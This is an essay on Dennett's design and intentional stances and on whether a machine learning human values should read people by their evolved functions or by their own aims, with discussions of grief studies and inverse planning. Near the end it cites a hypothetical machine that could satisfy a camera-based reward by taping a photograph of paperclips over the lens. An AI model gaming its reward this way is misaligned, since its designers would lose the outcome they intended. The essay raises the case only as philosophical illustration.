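# Reading human values by the design stance and by the intentional stance

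## What are the stances, and what is the personal level?

In the philosophy of mind, a stance is a strategy for predicting and explaining what a thing does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three. The physical stance means predicting a thing's behavior from its physical state and the laws of physics. The design stance means assuming that the thing works as designed and predicting its behavior on that basis. The intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do what those beliefs and desires make reasonable.

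People switch between these stances without noticing, and this usually does no harm. The choice starts to matter when someone is trying to work out what a person wants. Natural selection shaped human beings, so one can use the design stance to find purposes in a person that serve the spread of her genes, or the intentional stance to find aims that she would call her own. The two readings often differ, and a machine meant to learn human values by observing humans will learn different things depending on which it uses.

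### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stances by asking how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move.

One way to predict the machine's reply is to use physics. A person who knew the exact physical state of a 1971 machine could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until a piece of type struck paper and printed the reply. Dennett thought this labour pointless but granted that it would work in principle. In practice, people take the physical stance to a computer when something simple has gone wrong, such as a missing plug or flood water in the casing. In general, one can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance. But the stance assumes nothing about what the machine is for, so nothing in the physics distinguishes a breakdown from normal operation, and the same laws cover a burnt-out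 transistor and a sound one. The only errors in this stance are the predictor's own, such as a mismeasured voltage or a slip in the sums.

A programmer would predict the machine's moves differently, by working through the instructions in its program. She can work out its reply to any move, whatever the machine is made of, if she assumes that every part does its job. She can divide the same machine into strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or go all the way down to transistors and switches. At every scale the design stance relies on the notion of a function, something that a part is there to do, and a wiring diagram that left out the functions would not be a design in Dennett's sense. The stance also works on things that no engineer made, as when a gardener predicts that heavy pruning will thicken the foliage. It gives error a meaning, which is malfunction, the failure of a part to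 do what it is there to do. A machine that plays terrible chess because someone wrote it a terrible program is therefore not malfunctioning.

By 1971 the better chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move and expecting the machine to play it. This stance still assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is optimal, so the machine will pick the most rational move. Which move is most rational depends on what the predictor takes the machine's goals to be (checkmate, winning pieces, defence, each with some weight), the constraints of the rules and the position, and the machine's information, including any misinformation. That information can be about more than the board. For example, a different move may be best if the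 computer has information about its opponent's weakness for trading knights against bishops. For Dennett, calling the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires" is a small further step that doesn't change the calculation.

The intentional stance lets us identify a new sort of error. The machine may act sensibly on false information, or it may have the right information and still play a move that does not serve its goals. People are slow to attribute the second failure to one another. Dennett observed that when an acquaintance does something unexpected, others first suppose that she had not heard something or that she wanted something else, and only then doubt that she is rational.

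Suppose the computer leaves its queen where a pawn can take it. By the physical stance, currents flowed and produced a move. By the design stance, the machine malfunctioned if a faulty memory chip produced the move, but not if the program called for it. By the intentional stance, the move is a blunder if the machine wanted to win and had registered the pawn, though it may not be an error if the sacrifice forces mate four moves later.

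None of this requires deciding whether the computer really has beliefs. For Dennett, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the decision to do so "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". The intentional stance suits an opponent, the design stance suits someone redesigning the machine, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it. (*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes the view, held by many philosophers, that the computer's goals have only derived intentionality, meaning that their purpose comes from its makers and users.) Dennett's pragmatic attitude is good enough for a chess player, who risks only losing a game, but less clearly so for a machine that will act on a person's behalf according to the goals it ascribes to her.

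### The person and her parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), two years before the paper on stances, Dennett drew a different distinction, between two levels at which one can explain what a human being does. Explanations at the personal level refer to what the whole person thinks, wants and does, while those at the subpersonal level refer to the person's parts, such as brain systems, and what they do. Dennett's worked example was pain, and the distinction appears in the book's section on that topic, as Dänzer (2023) notes in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*.

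A woman touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away. She is in pain, she can tell which finger it is in, and the pain made her pull back. According to the account of Dennett's view in Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* (2000), there is nothing more to say at the personal level. Explaining further means changing level and describing the nerves that carry signals from the skin towards the brain, and others that carry signals out to the muscles of the arm. That explanation may be true and useful, but it does not mention pain. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) quotes Dennett on this change of level: "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well".

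A subpersonal explanation can be psychological rather than neural. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, describes how psychologists in the early 1960s began to break a person's capacities down into simpler ones. In an example from Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, the capacity to see depth might be divided between one subsystem that discriminates between inputs and another that evaluates the information. Each of these tasks is divided in turn into tasks that require less intelligence, until they are so simple that mechanical or biological laws account for them and we no longer need to talk of discriminating and evaluating. This lets psychologists explain an intelligent capacity without assuming an equally intelligent little person in the head.

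The personal and subpersonal levels classify explanations and descriptions, and leave open what the things described are. Dänzer points out that a belief described at the personal level could turn out to be the same state as a computational state described at the subpersonal level. A thing can also have parts without having a personal level. A mass of gas is made of molecules, for example, but Hornsby remarks that the explanations suited to the gas are as impersonal as those suited to the molecules. Philosophers still dispute how the two levels connect and whether a part of a person can have aims that the person lacks.

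The level of an explanation and its stance vary independently, although the beliefs and desires that one ascribes from the intentional stance are also the staple of personal-level explanation. The level is a matter of whether the explanation is about the whole person or a part of her. The stance is what one assumes in order to predict that person or part. In Hornsby's example, a woman boards a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster, and anyone who explains her behaviour by that belief takes the intentional stance to a whole person. One can also take the design stance to a whole person, as in Dennett's case of a psychiatric hospital attendant who has given up on reasoning with a compulsively contrary patient and manages him by working from the known pattern of his responses.

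Both stances can also be taken toward parts of a person. A cardiologist who expects a heart to pump takes the design stance toward an organ. A vision scientist who describes the visual system as judging how far away a wall is takes the intentional stance toward part of the brain. Dennett rejected such talk about parts in 1969 but had accepted it by 1978, a change of mind that Dänzer calls radical. So taking the design stance is different from doing brain science, and one can take it toward a whole person. At that level, the two stances offer competing accounts of what she wants.

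### Natural selection in the designer's place

A chess computer has designers, and we can ask them what its parts are for. To take the design stance toward a human being, we need a substitute for the designers, usually natural selection. Dennett already relied on natural selection in 1971, in a thought experiment about a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and decay, but can differ from humans in every other way. If natural selection has been at work there, an observer can assume that the creatures respond to at least some of the common events of their world in ways that normally help them survive and propagate. Once she has worked out what threatens them and what sustains them, she can estimate which goals would be best for them to have and start ascribing desires to them.

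The thought experiment moves quickly from what the creatures need to what they want. Inferring wants from needs is a sensible first guess about beings we know nothing else about, and Dennett treated the underlying estimates as always open to revision. Humans are a harder case because we can ask them what they want, and their answers may have little to do with propagation.

The biological counterpart of an engineer's intention is a selected function, the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its selected function because pumping well helped ancestors leave more descendants. The noise didn't help them, so it is a by-product. Since a selected function depends on what the trait did for ancestors, a heart with a defect from birth can count as malfunctioning even though it has never worked properly.

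Selection favours a trait for its contribution to the spread of genes, and biologists measure an organism's contribution by its inclusive fitness: its effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. Relatives count because they carry copies of many of the same genes. How much they count is the subject of a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

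*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number the relative gains. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a given gene in one of them has a copy in the other through common descent. For full siblings it is 1/2. Suppose a female has one fewer offspring because she helps her brother, and her help lets him raise three more. Then *c* is 1 and *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. Since *rb* is greater than *c*, selection favours the help. Her motive doesn't affect the result, which is the same whether she is fond of her brother or merely unable to ignore his calls.

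### What a value learner needs first

A value learner is a machine that infers what people value from evidence about them and acts on the result. The evidence might be what they choose, what they say, or what they complain about afterwards. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, with the right weights and exceptions, in a form a machine could follow, so it seems more promising to have the machine work it out by watching people.

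The machine must interpret a human's behavior before it can learn what the human values. A man who loses to his daughter at chess every evening may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be letting her win. A record of his hand movements alone does not show which, just as a physical description of the chess computer does not show which of its moves are blunders. The machine can attribute goals and errors to him only by taking a stance. From the design stance, it will look for functions and treat departures from them as malfunctions. From the intentional stance, it will look for desires and attribute the departures to ignorance or poor reasoning. It cannot use the person's values to choose a stance, because it has not yet learned them.

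A fertile woman uses contraception for years and later adopts and raises an unrelated child. From the design stance, her evolved mechanisms for sex and parental care are running without spreading her genes, which is the effect natural selection favoured them for. From the intentional stance, she first wanted to avoid pregnancy and later wanted to raise a child, and both times she acted sensibly and got what she wanted.

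## What purposes does the design stance find in a human?

Someone who thinks the woman's evolved mechanisms are running without their proper effect must already know what that effect is. Evolved traits come with no manual, so biologists have to work out a trait's purpose from the trait itself. This is reverse engineering, which archaeologists also do with machines that nobody remembers how to use.

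The Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from ancient Greece, turned up in a shipwreck in 1900. It could have been a clock or the works of a moving statue. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, reports that calculations of how fast the wheels turned showed it would have tracked the planets accurately, given what was then known of their motions. It would have made a good planetarium, so it almost certainly was one. The same reasoning can rule a purpose out. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought that a device called a cerce was movable staging for building cathedral vaults. A later historian, John Fitchen, objected that it would have been too weak when extended, and that its use would have left irregularities that the vaults do not have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template.

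Both arguments assume that the object served its purpose well. According to Dennett, biologists make the same assumption when they interpret organisms, with natural selection in place of the maker.

### From a trait to its function

Dennett's example is a species of bird that lays four eggs. A biologist who wants to know why starts by supposing that four is better than three or five, and asks what would make that true. Perhaps food is scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that a chick has an 80% chance of surviving to leave a nest of three, a 70% chance in a nest of four and a 50% chance in a nest of five. The average numbers of survivors are then 2.4, 2.8 and 2.5, so four eggs is best. The biologist can test this explanation by adding a fifth egg to some of the nests. Fewer chicks should survive from those nests than from the nests with four eggs.

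If the nests of five do better after all, she looks for a drawback she overlooked rather than concluding that the birds are badly designed. Perhaps parents who feed five chicks are too worn out to breed the following year, so four is best over a lifetime. She can test that claim too. Biologists who work like this are called adaptationists, because they explain traits by assuming that selection designed them well. Dennett thinks they learn more from a failed prediction than from a successful one, because a successful one leaves them with little but admiration for nature.

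The same method works on the human taste for sugar. Sugar provides energy, and ripe fruit has more sugar than unripe fruit. An animal that enjoys sweetness will pick the better fruit without knowing anything about energy, so the taste plausibly has the function of steering animals towards energy-rich plants. If so, a lineage that lives on meat has no use for the taste, and selection will not remove mutations that break it. Cats fit this prediction. They lack a working copy of one of the genes for the sweet receptor and are indifferent to sugar. This shows that an animal with a tongue doesn't automatically like sweetness, but it is not conclusive evidence for the proposed function, because the ancestors of cats may have lost the taste first and given up plants afterwards.

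The function of parental love is easy to guess. Human infants are helpless for years, and ancestors who cared no more for their own babies than for anyone else's would have left few descendants. The predictions worth testing are about the details. If selection shaped parental love, then by Hamilton's rule parents should feel most strongly about the children whose survival would add most to the spread of the parents' genes, which depends partly on the child's age.

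### Grief and reproductive value

Biologists call the number of offspring that an individual of a given age can still expect its reproductive value. For a female of age *x*, in a population of constant size, it is

*v*(*x*) = Σ [*l*(*y*) / *l*(*x*)] × *m*(*y*), summed over all ages *y* from *x* onwards

Here *l*(*y*) is the share of newborns who survive to age *y*, so the fraction in brackets is the chance that someone alive at *x* will reach *y*. *m*(*y*) is the average number of offspring a female has at age *y*. Suppose that half of all girls die before they are fifteen, and that those who reach fifteen have four children on average. A newborn girl then has a reproductive value of 2, and a fifteen-year-old has a value of 4. A thirty-year-old who can expect two more children also has a value of 2. Where almost every girl survives to fifteen, a newborn's value is nearly as high as a fifteen-year-old's.

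In a 1989 study, Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang tested whether grief follows this curve. They asked Canadian adults to imagine that two sons, or two daughters, of different ages had died in a car accident, and to judge which death the parent would grieve for more. The children's ages ran from one day to fifty years, in ten steps. The researchers used these choices to give each age a grief score, placing two ages further apart the more consistently people ranked one above the other. The scores rose until just before adolescence and then fell.

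The researchers compared the scores with two curves of reproductive value, one based on Canadian population data and the other on data from the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, an essay about the study, gives the correlations as 0.64 with the Canadian curve and 0.92 with the !Kung curve, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of the difference probably comes from the childhood years. The grief scores climb from birth, and so does reproductive value in a population where many children die young, but in modern Canada that part of the curve is nearly flat. If parents were estimating reproductive value, even unconsciously, Canadians would go by Canadian conditions. The essay concludes that parents have instead inherited an emotion that selection tuned under older conditions.

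A correlation of 0.92 is very high for psychology, but this one is weaker evidence than it looks because it was calculated across ten ages, not across people. Accounts of the study disagree on whether 221 or 436 adults took part, but more raters would make the ten scores more precise without adding data points. The ten scores are also not independent, since neighbouring ages have similar values on both curves, and any two quantities that rise through childhood and fall through adulthood will correlate strongly. *Psychobiological and evolutionary perspectives on coping and health characteristics following loss* reports that Crawford and colleagues also found that grief tracked reproductive value better than it tracked the child's age. That comparison is a weak test, because grief that rises and then falls cannot follow age in a straight line.

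An explanation that doesn't involve evolution might fit the ratings nearly as well. The raters may have thought that parents grow more attached to a child over the years, and that a death is worse the more life it cuts off. Together, these two ideas would also produce a peak somewhere in youth. Reproductive value is, moreover, an imperfect measure of what a parent stands to lose, because it leaves out how much the child still depends on the parent. A twenty-year-old, for example, has many children to come but needs little protection. And the !Kung are a modern people whose way of life has changed a good deal, so their curve is only a stand-in for that of the ancestors whose emotions selection shaped.

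The study also measured imagined grief, in adults who need not have been parents. The essay reasonably replies that the thought of losing a child makes a parent careful, whereas grief after a death comes too late to protect anyone. Still, evidence from people who are really in mourning helps. Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a child dies*, collected ratings from 263 bereaved parents. Parents grieved more for children who they thought resembled their own side of the family than for those who took after their spouse's. A father might use resemblance as a clue that the child is his, though a mother doesn't need one. Andrews, Altman and colleagues (2021) studied 619 people who had sought help for grief. Older mourners spent less time than younger ones brooding on the causes of a child's death, and more on the causes of other losses, such as the death of a young relative other than a parent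 or child. Both findings fit the general idea that grief is sensitive to genetic loss, but neither tests the match with the !Kung curve, which was the striking part of the 1989 result.

### The trouble with plausible stories

Crawford and colleagues used grief to measure how much parents value a child, which leaves open what grief itself is for. *Child mortality and parental grief (2020)* points out that the death of a child was very common through human history and that grief greatly reduces the griever's own fitness, so any evolutionary explanation has to account for this harm. *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment* proposes that the harm makes grief useful because it makes grief hard to fake. On this view, grief shows other people that the mourner forms real commitments, and selection favoured it because people used this signal to choose companions. *Evolutionizing grief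 (2013)* divides grief into parts with separate functions: rumination and sadness help a mourner accept a permanent loss and adjust to life without the dead person, while other symptoms belong to the search for someone who might still come back. May (2026), in *Why Do We Grieve?*, suggests that adult grief may have no function at all. It could be an unavoidable by-product of the distress that is useful to infants when a close relative leaves them.

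The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had this sort of abundance in mind when they attacked adaptationism in a 1979 paper. They called their target the Panglossian paradigm, after the character in Voltaire who believes that everything is for the best. According to Dennett, they objected that one can always invent a story in which a trait is useful, so a plausible story isn't necessarily true.

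Dennett accepts that, but replies that stories have consequences, and a false one will sooner or later produce a false prediction. If grief is a signal, mourners should probably show more of it when the people watching are potential friends or partners. If it is left over from infancy, the adults who grieve hardest should tend to be those who protested most at separation as babies. Dennett also defends the assumption of good design as indispensable to interpreters. People who wonder why John turned down a party invitation begin by supposing that he had a reason, and the biologist who wonders about the eggs does the same. He sees no stable halfway position, because anyone who says that eyes are for seeing has already accepted that selection favours traits for particular effects.

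This reply works well against someone who wants to reject all talk of function in biology, but less well against someone who doubts a particular function. Dennett grants that harmful traits sometimes spread through a whole population and that the way organisms develop limits what selection can do. But if a biologist may answer every failed prediction by adding another factor, no result could show that a trait is a by-product or simply a poor design. The revised explanation has to yield a new prediction that could also fail, and the adaptationist has to be willing to give up at some point. The evidence for a function is also much stronger for eyes than for grief, so it is reasonable to be confident about eyes and doubtful about grief. For most of what people would count as their values, the evidence is closer to that for grief, so a value learner that relied on evolved functions would often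 be using guesses.

### Consulting the designer

Dennett turns to natural selection when treating a person as rational stops working. He was once recruited to umpire a baseball game, and on a close call he jerked up his thumb, the signal for "out", while shouting "safe". The players asked which he had meant, and he did not know. He decided in favour of the shout because he had far more practice at speaking than at signalling, but he thought anybody else could have reached that verdict just as well. Looking inside his brain might not have helped, since both intentions might have been there.

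When a robot does something equally ambiguous, its users can ask what it ought to have meant, given what they use it for. If that gives no stable answer, they can ask the people who built it. Dennett says we should consult the designers of human beings too, "just as we do with other artifacts". Our designer is natural selection, which built us as survival vehicles for our genes.

Suppose a man who is trying to lose weight eats a third slice of cake, knowing exactly what is in it. Reverse engineering can make sense of this where ignorance and the aims he admits to cannot, because it explains why people have an appetite for sugar strong enough to override their plans. But this is a different sort of answer from the one he would give if we asked him. We can't learn from it whether he wanted the third slice, all things considered, just as the players couldn't learn from the evolution of speech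 and gesture whether the umpire had meant "safe". Even with the robot, Dennett treats the builders' opinion as useful evidence that may not settle the question, and how much authority any designer has over what a thing is for is itself disputed.

We cannot ask natural selection what a design is for, so Dennett proposes taking the intentional stance towards the process of selection itself. We treat it as though it wanted the birds to leave many descendants and recognised that four eggs was the way to get them. He does not think that selection has a mind. Bad variants arise along with good ones, but the bad ones disappear, so what remains looks like an unbroken run of good decisions. A biologist could in principle describe all this birth by birth and death by death, without mentioning reasons, but would miss the pattern that makes prediction possible.

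If that is right, someone who reads the woman in the earlier example by the design stance is still using the intentional stance, but is applying it to the selection process rather than to the woman herself. They are treating selection as an agent that "wants" her genes to spread.

### Does selection want anything?

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that only the woman is an agent, because an agent needs beliefs as well as desires, and attributing beliefs to natural selection explains nothing. Beliefs are useful in explanations because they can be false. We explain why a driver failed to stop by saying that he took the clutch for the brake. Von Bülow tries attributing to selection the beliefs that sharp eyes help an animal to reproduce in daylight and that in a dark cave the resources would be better used for something else. But selection does not make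 mistakes like the driver's. A few sharp-eyed animals may die in a lightning strike, but over many animals and generations, better eyesight spreads wherever it helps. So a biologist never has to say that selection favoured a trait because it mistakenly believed the trait was better. It is enough to say that the trait was better, so the intentional stance is not needed.

Von Bülow makes selection sound more reliable than it is, because in small populations chance can spread a harmful variant to every member. But the objection still holds, because bad luck explains such a case, and the idea that selection held a false belief adds nothing to that explanation.

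It is also unclear which goal to ascribe to selection. Selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes, and von Bülow remarks that a single agent behind both would look schizophrenic. Talk of what selection wants makes sense only for one population at a time.

Von Bülow suggests that we think of a filter instead of an agent, and calls this the selection stance. We assume that a process keeps favouring some quality and whatever promotes it. In evolution, that quality is success at reproducing. For example, some birds that nest on the ground pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near. This lures the predator away, the chicks live, and the habit spreads, although neither the bird nor anything else ever understood why it works. To see why it works, a biologist must still treat the predator as an agent that wants to eat the bird and believes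 it cannot fly. But that is taking the intentional stance towards an animal, and selection itself need not be treated as an agent. Von Bülow describes these arguments as persuasive at best, which seems too modest about the one concerning belief.

We can take the design stance towards people whether or not we treat selection as an agent. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish a version of the stance that requires an intentional stance towards a designer from one that does not, and the second is enough for biology. Pumping is the heart's selected function whether or not anyone finds it helpful to speak of selection as wanting it. But how we treat selection does affect the status of fitness. If selection is an agent, a machine that promoted the spread of a person's genes would at least serve somebody's goal, if only in a manner of speaking. If selection is a filter, the machine would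 promote a quality that the filter happened to select for and that perhaps nobody wants.

### Many functions, and one behind them

On either view of selection, a reverse engineer first finds the many functions of a human's parts, rather than fitness. Eyes are for seeing, the taste for sugar is for picking out energy-rich food, and parental love is for keeping children alive. As von Bülow observes, an animal has to live long enough to reproduce, there are countless ways to survive, and the link between a given trait and reproduction can be far from obvious. The link can also change. Good eyesight might matter mainly for avoiding predators at one time and for choosing mates later, and in between it may have no single function.

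She finds fitness only when she keeps asking why. The taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit, the fruit gave them energy, the energy kept them alive, and the survivors had children. She can trace eyesight or parental love in the same way, and every such chain ends in the spread of genes. Fitness is the common reason selection kept all these functions, but it is not the specific function of any organ or instinct in the way that pumping is the function of the heart.

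A value learner that took the design stance toward a person would therefore have to decide how far up these chains to go. It could stop at the functions of parts, and most people would welcome help with many of those, such as seeing clearly and keeping their children safe. But these functions can conflict. If a hungry mother has one meal and a hungry child, her hunger serves to get her fed and her love to get the child fed, and a list of functions does not settle who should eat. The machine could settle it, at least in principle, by using inclusive fitness, comparing the offspring that each of them can still expect and weighting the child's by relatedness. That gives it a reason to go all the way up the chains, but it would then value the child's life only for the copies of the mother's genes that the child may pass on.

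## What aims does the intentional stance find in the same human?

The hungry mother wants her child to eat and would like to eat too, but she probably has no opinion about copies of her genes. The intentional stance is concerned with wants like hers. An interpreter cannot see them and needs a way to infer them from her situation and behaviour.

According to Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), the interpreter works out which beliefs and desires a rational agent ought to have, "given its place in the world and its purpose", and then predicts that the agent will act on them.

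For beliefs, "ought" means roughly that people know the truths that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn. If a woman watched someone load a gun, we assume she knows it is loaded, and only an outlandish story would persuade us otherwise. We don't assume she knows how many people in the room were wearing glasses, because she had no reason to care. False beliefs need explaining, and we usually explain them by pointing to true beliefs. For example, she has the wrong time for the train because she got it from a friend who she rightly believes is honest and generally well informed.

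The interpreter starts with desires that need no further reason: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. She then adds desires for whatever the person believes will help to get these things. Strange or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do.

Dennett's list of desires, which is only a first guess about anybody, includes procreation. The intentional stance therefore starts by ascribing to the woman who uses contraception much the same purpose that a reverse engineer would find in her. But if she takes a pill every morning for years, knowing what it does, the interpreter has to conclude that she does not want a child at present, because a rational agent who wanted one would stop. The reverse engineer has no such reason to revise the purpose, because her behavior cannot change what her traits were selected for.

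### Putting the recipe into numbers

A machine needs a more exact version of the recipe, one that also allows for mistakes. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a similar formula in physics. On this assumption, the probability that a person with goal *g* takes action *a* rises with the exponential of the action's value to her:

P(*a* | *g*) = exp(*β* × *V*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *V*(*b*, *g*)), summed over all the actions *b* open to her

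Here *V*(*a*, *g*) is how much the action is worth to someone with that goal. The rationality parameter, *β*, measures how reliably she picks the better action. When *β* is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. In between she makes mistakes, but those that lose more value are rarer.

The formula runs from goals to actions, and an interpreter needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this:

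P(*g* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *g*) × P(*g*)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before the person acted. A goal is more credible if it was plausible to begin with and if someone who had it would probably have acted as she did. Cognitive scientists call this inference inverse planning. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) presented it as a precise form of Dennett's intentional stance and tested whether people interpret one another this way.

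Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked spots. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien, and paused the film at various points to ask where it was heading. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to spot B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people thought it unlikely that the alien wanted to reach B. When the wall had no gap, the same detour did not make B seem less likely. Across 99 clips, an inverse planning model that let the alien change its mind on the way correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings.

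That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move reached 0.96. The gap was slightly wider in a second experiment, in which people judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point on its path. Inverse planning scored 0.95 and the crude rule 0.91. The experiments measured how people interpret behaviour, not whether their interpretations are correct.

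The more useful result for a value learner comes from a simpler model, which gave the alien one fixed goal and so could explain a detour only as random error. This model matched people's ratings best with *β* at 0.5, whereas the model that allowed the goal to change did best with *β* at 2. An interpreter who considers too few aims will therefore tend to mistake a second aim for irrationality.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a close relative of this method in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to act so that it collects as much of a numerical reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's actions and infers the reward the agent seems to be pursuing. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) dates its first formulation to 2000 and describes a later version in which higher-reward actions are exponentially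 more probable, much as in the Boltzmann formula. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), inverse reinforcement learning seeks a reward that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning models a planner, possibly with limited rationality, and infers the intention behind its actions. The difference is small when both assume Boltzmann rationality.

A learner can find out more from people who make some mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the learner can assume only that the viewer's choices will become nearly as good as the best option on average, it can learn which option suits her best, but no method is guaranteed to reveal how much better that option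 is than the others. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known *β*, and her own estimates settle down over time, the learner can recover the differences in value too. Intuitively, a viewer who still picks a comedy fairly often must like comedies nearly as much as thrillers. If she picked thrillers every time, we could not tell whether she mildly preferred them or hated everything else.

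Boltzmann rationality remains the standard assumption. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses it for robots that learn from human demonstrations, and chatbot developers also rely on it when they train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The source of the hypotheses has changed since 2009, when Baker and colleagues wrote out the possible goals and the layout of each maze by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of the scene and writes a small program that represents the agent and its surroundings. A separate routine then infers the agent's goals and beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann formula for its actions. The system's judgments were closer to people's than those of OpenAI's o3, a larger model that answered the questions directly. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the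 choice of which mental states to model and adjusts that choice as it goes. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, the inferred goal is itself a program, so the learner is no longer limited to a fixed list of goals.

### Her own plans or her fitness

Suppose a value learner has two hypotheses about the woman who uses contraception. One is that she is following her own plans, which for now do not include a pregnancy. The other is that she is trying to maximise her inclusive fitness. Suppose also that contraception is worth 2 units more than its alternative on the first hypothesis and 2 units less on the second, and that *β* is 1. With only two options, the formula depends on nothing but the difference in value:

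P(contraception | her own plans) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²) ≈ 0.88

P(contraception | fitness) = 1 / (1 + *e*²) ≈ 0.12

A single choice of contraception favours the first hypothesis by *e*², or about 7.4 to 1. Five independent choices favour it by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. After five choices, even a learner that started out thinking fitness a thousand times more likely would favour her own plans by about 22 to 1.

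If the woman decided once to take the pill and has followed a routine ever since, taking it on five mornings is closer to one independent decision than to five. But over the years she has presumably renewed prescriptions and discussed it with partners, so five independent decisions seems a modest estimate.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes a fixed planner, a fixed way of turning goals into actions. With *β* at 0.1 instead of 1, the same five choices would favour her own plans by less than 3 to 1. The learner cannot infer *β* from her choices alone, because a person who values contraception by 2 units with *β* at 1 behaves exactly like one who values it by 4 units with *β* at 0.5. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that getting this parameter wrong amounts to rescaling the reward. With *β* at −1,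 she would tend to do whatever served her goals worst, and the same choices would favour fitness by 22,000 to 1. Nobody thinks people are like that, but observation alone cannot separate a planner from a reward, so the reason for dismissing this planner must come from elsewhere.

The woman's five choices count against the hypothesis that she is aiming at fitness, but they have no bearing on whether selection favoured her ancestors' sexual desire because it led to children.

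### How specific is an aim?

The odds compare only the hypotheses that the learner includes. One woman may use contraception because she wants to finish a degree, and another because she wants to travel. The learner could not infer which aim a woman has just from observing her take five hundred pills.

Philosophers have worried about an extreme version of this problem, which Steve Petersen (2020) retells in *Machines learning values*. A small dark patch crosses a frog's field of vision, and the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows a metal pellet. It may have mistaken the pellet for a fly, for food, or for something that would enhance its inclusive fitness. Or it may have registered only a small dark flying thing, in which case it made no mistake, since the pellet was one. In an ordinary pond, small dark flying things are mostly flies, flies are food, and food helps frogs reproduce, so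 the frog would behave the same way on every reading. Dennett doubts that there is any fact about which reading is correct, and Petersen has increasingly come to agree.

Petersen argues, though, that richer behaviour narrows the candidate aims. If the frog snapped only when it also sensed warmth, "small dark thing" would no longer explain its behaviour. If it also had acute smell and hearing, learned from experience what is worth snapping at, and left a hail of metal pellets to look for somewhere with more flies, it would be hard to deny that it was after flies. A sceptic could still say that it was only after whatever set off its various senses. Petersen mentions the philosopher Fred Dretske's reply that this works only while the list of triggers is fixed, and an animal that keeps learning new ways to recognise a fly has no fixed list.

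The argument builds on Dennett's discussion of a thermostat in *True Believers*. A simple thermostat's internal state can be read as a belief that the room is too cold, but if an engineer connected the same device to a water tank, that state would be about the water level. If the engineer gave it an eye that could spot people shivering, enough geography to expect cold weather in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel, hardly any job except heating a room would suit it. Dennett says a system can become so complex that a single interpretation is practically inevitable, though never strictly so.

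Petersen applies this to aims as well as beliefs. A machine that receives a reward whenever its camera shows paperclips might want paperclips, or it might want only the sight of them, which it could get by taping a photograph over the lens. If it is also rewarded for the feel of wire and the tinkle of clips landing on a pile, paperclips become the better guess about what it wants. Petersen thinks evolution similarly made eating, sex and caring for children rewarding for humans. Enough people reproduce as a result, but he denies that reproduction is our "one true final goal". The things we find rewarding point at least as well to happiness or life satisfaction.

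The caution in "at least as well" is justified if we consider only the list of rewards. An animal that selection had built to reproduce would enjoy food, sex and the company of its children, and so would one that wanted to be happy. Adding more rewards of the same sort would not help us tell the two apart, but we can do so by watching how they behave when reproduction and happiness require different actions. People face many such situations because they understand what their actions lead to. A frog doesn't consider how many descendants it has before eating a fly, but the woman can have sex without conceiving and can raise a child who is no relation, knowing in both cases what she is doing. Petersen is right that richness matters, but it matters because it creates situations in which rival aims would lead to different actions.

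This makes fitness a poor candidate for what she wants, but several other aims remain possible. Petersen is no more specific than happiness, life satisfaction "or some such".

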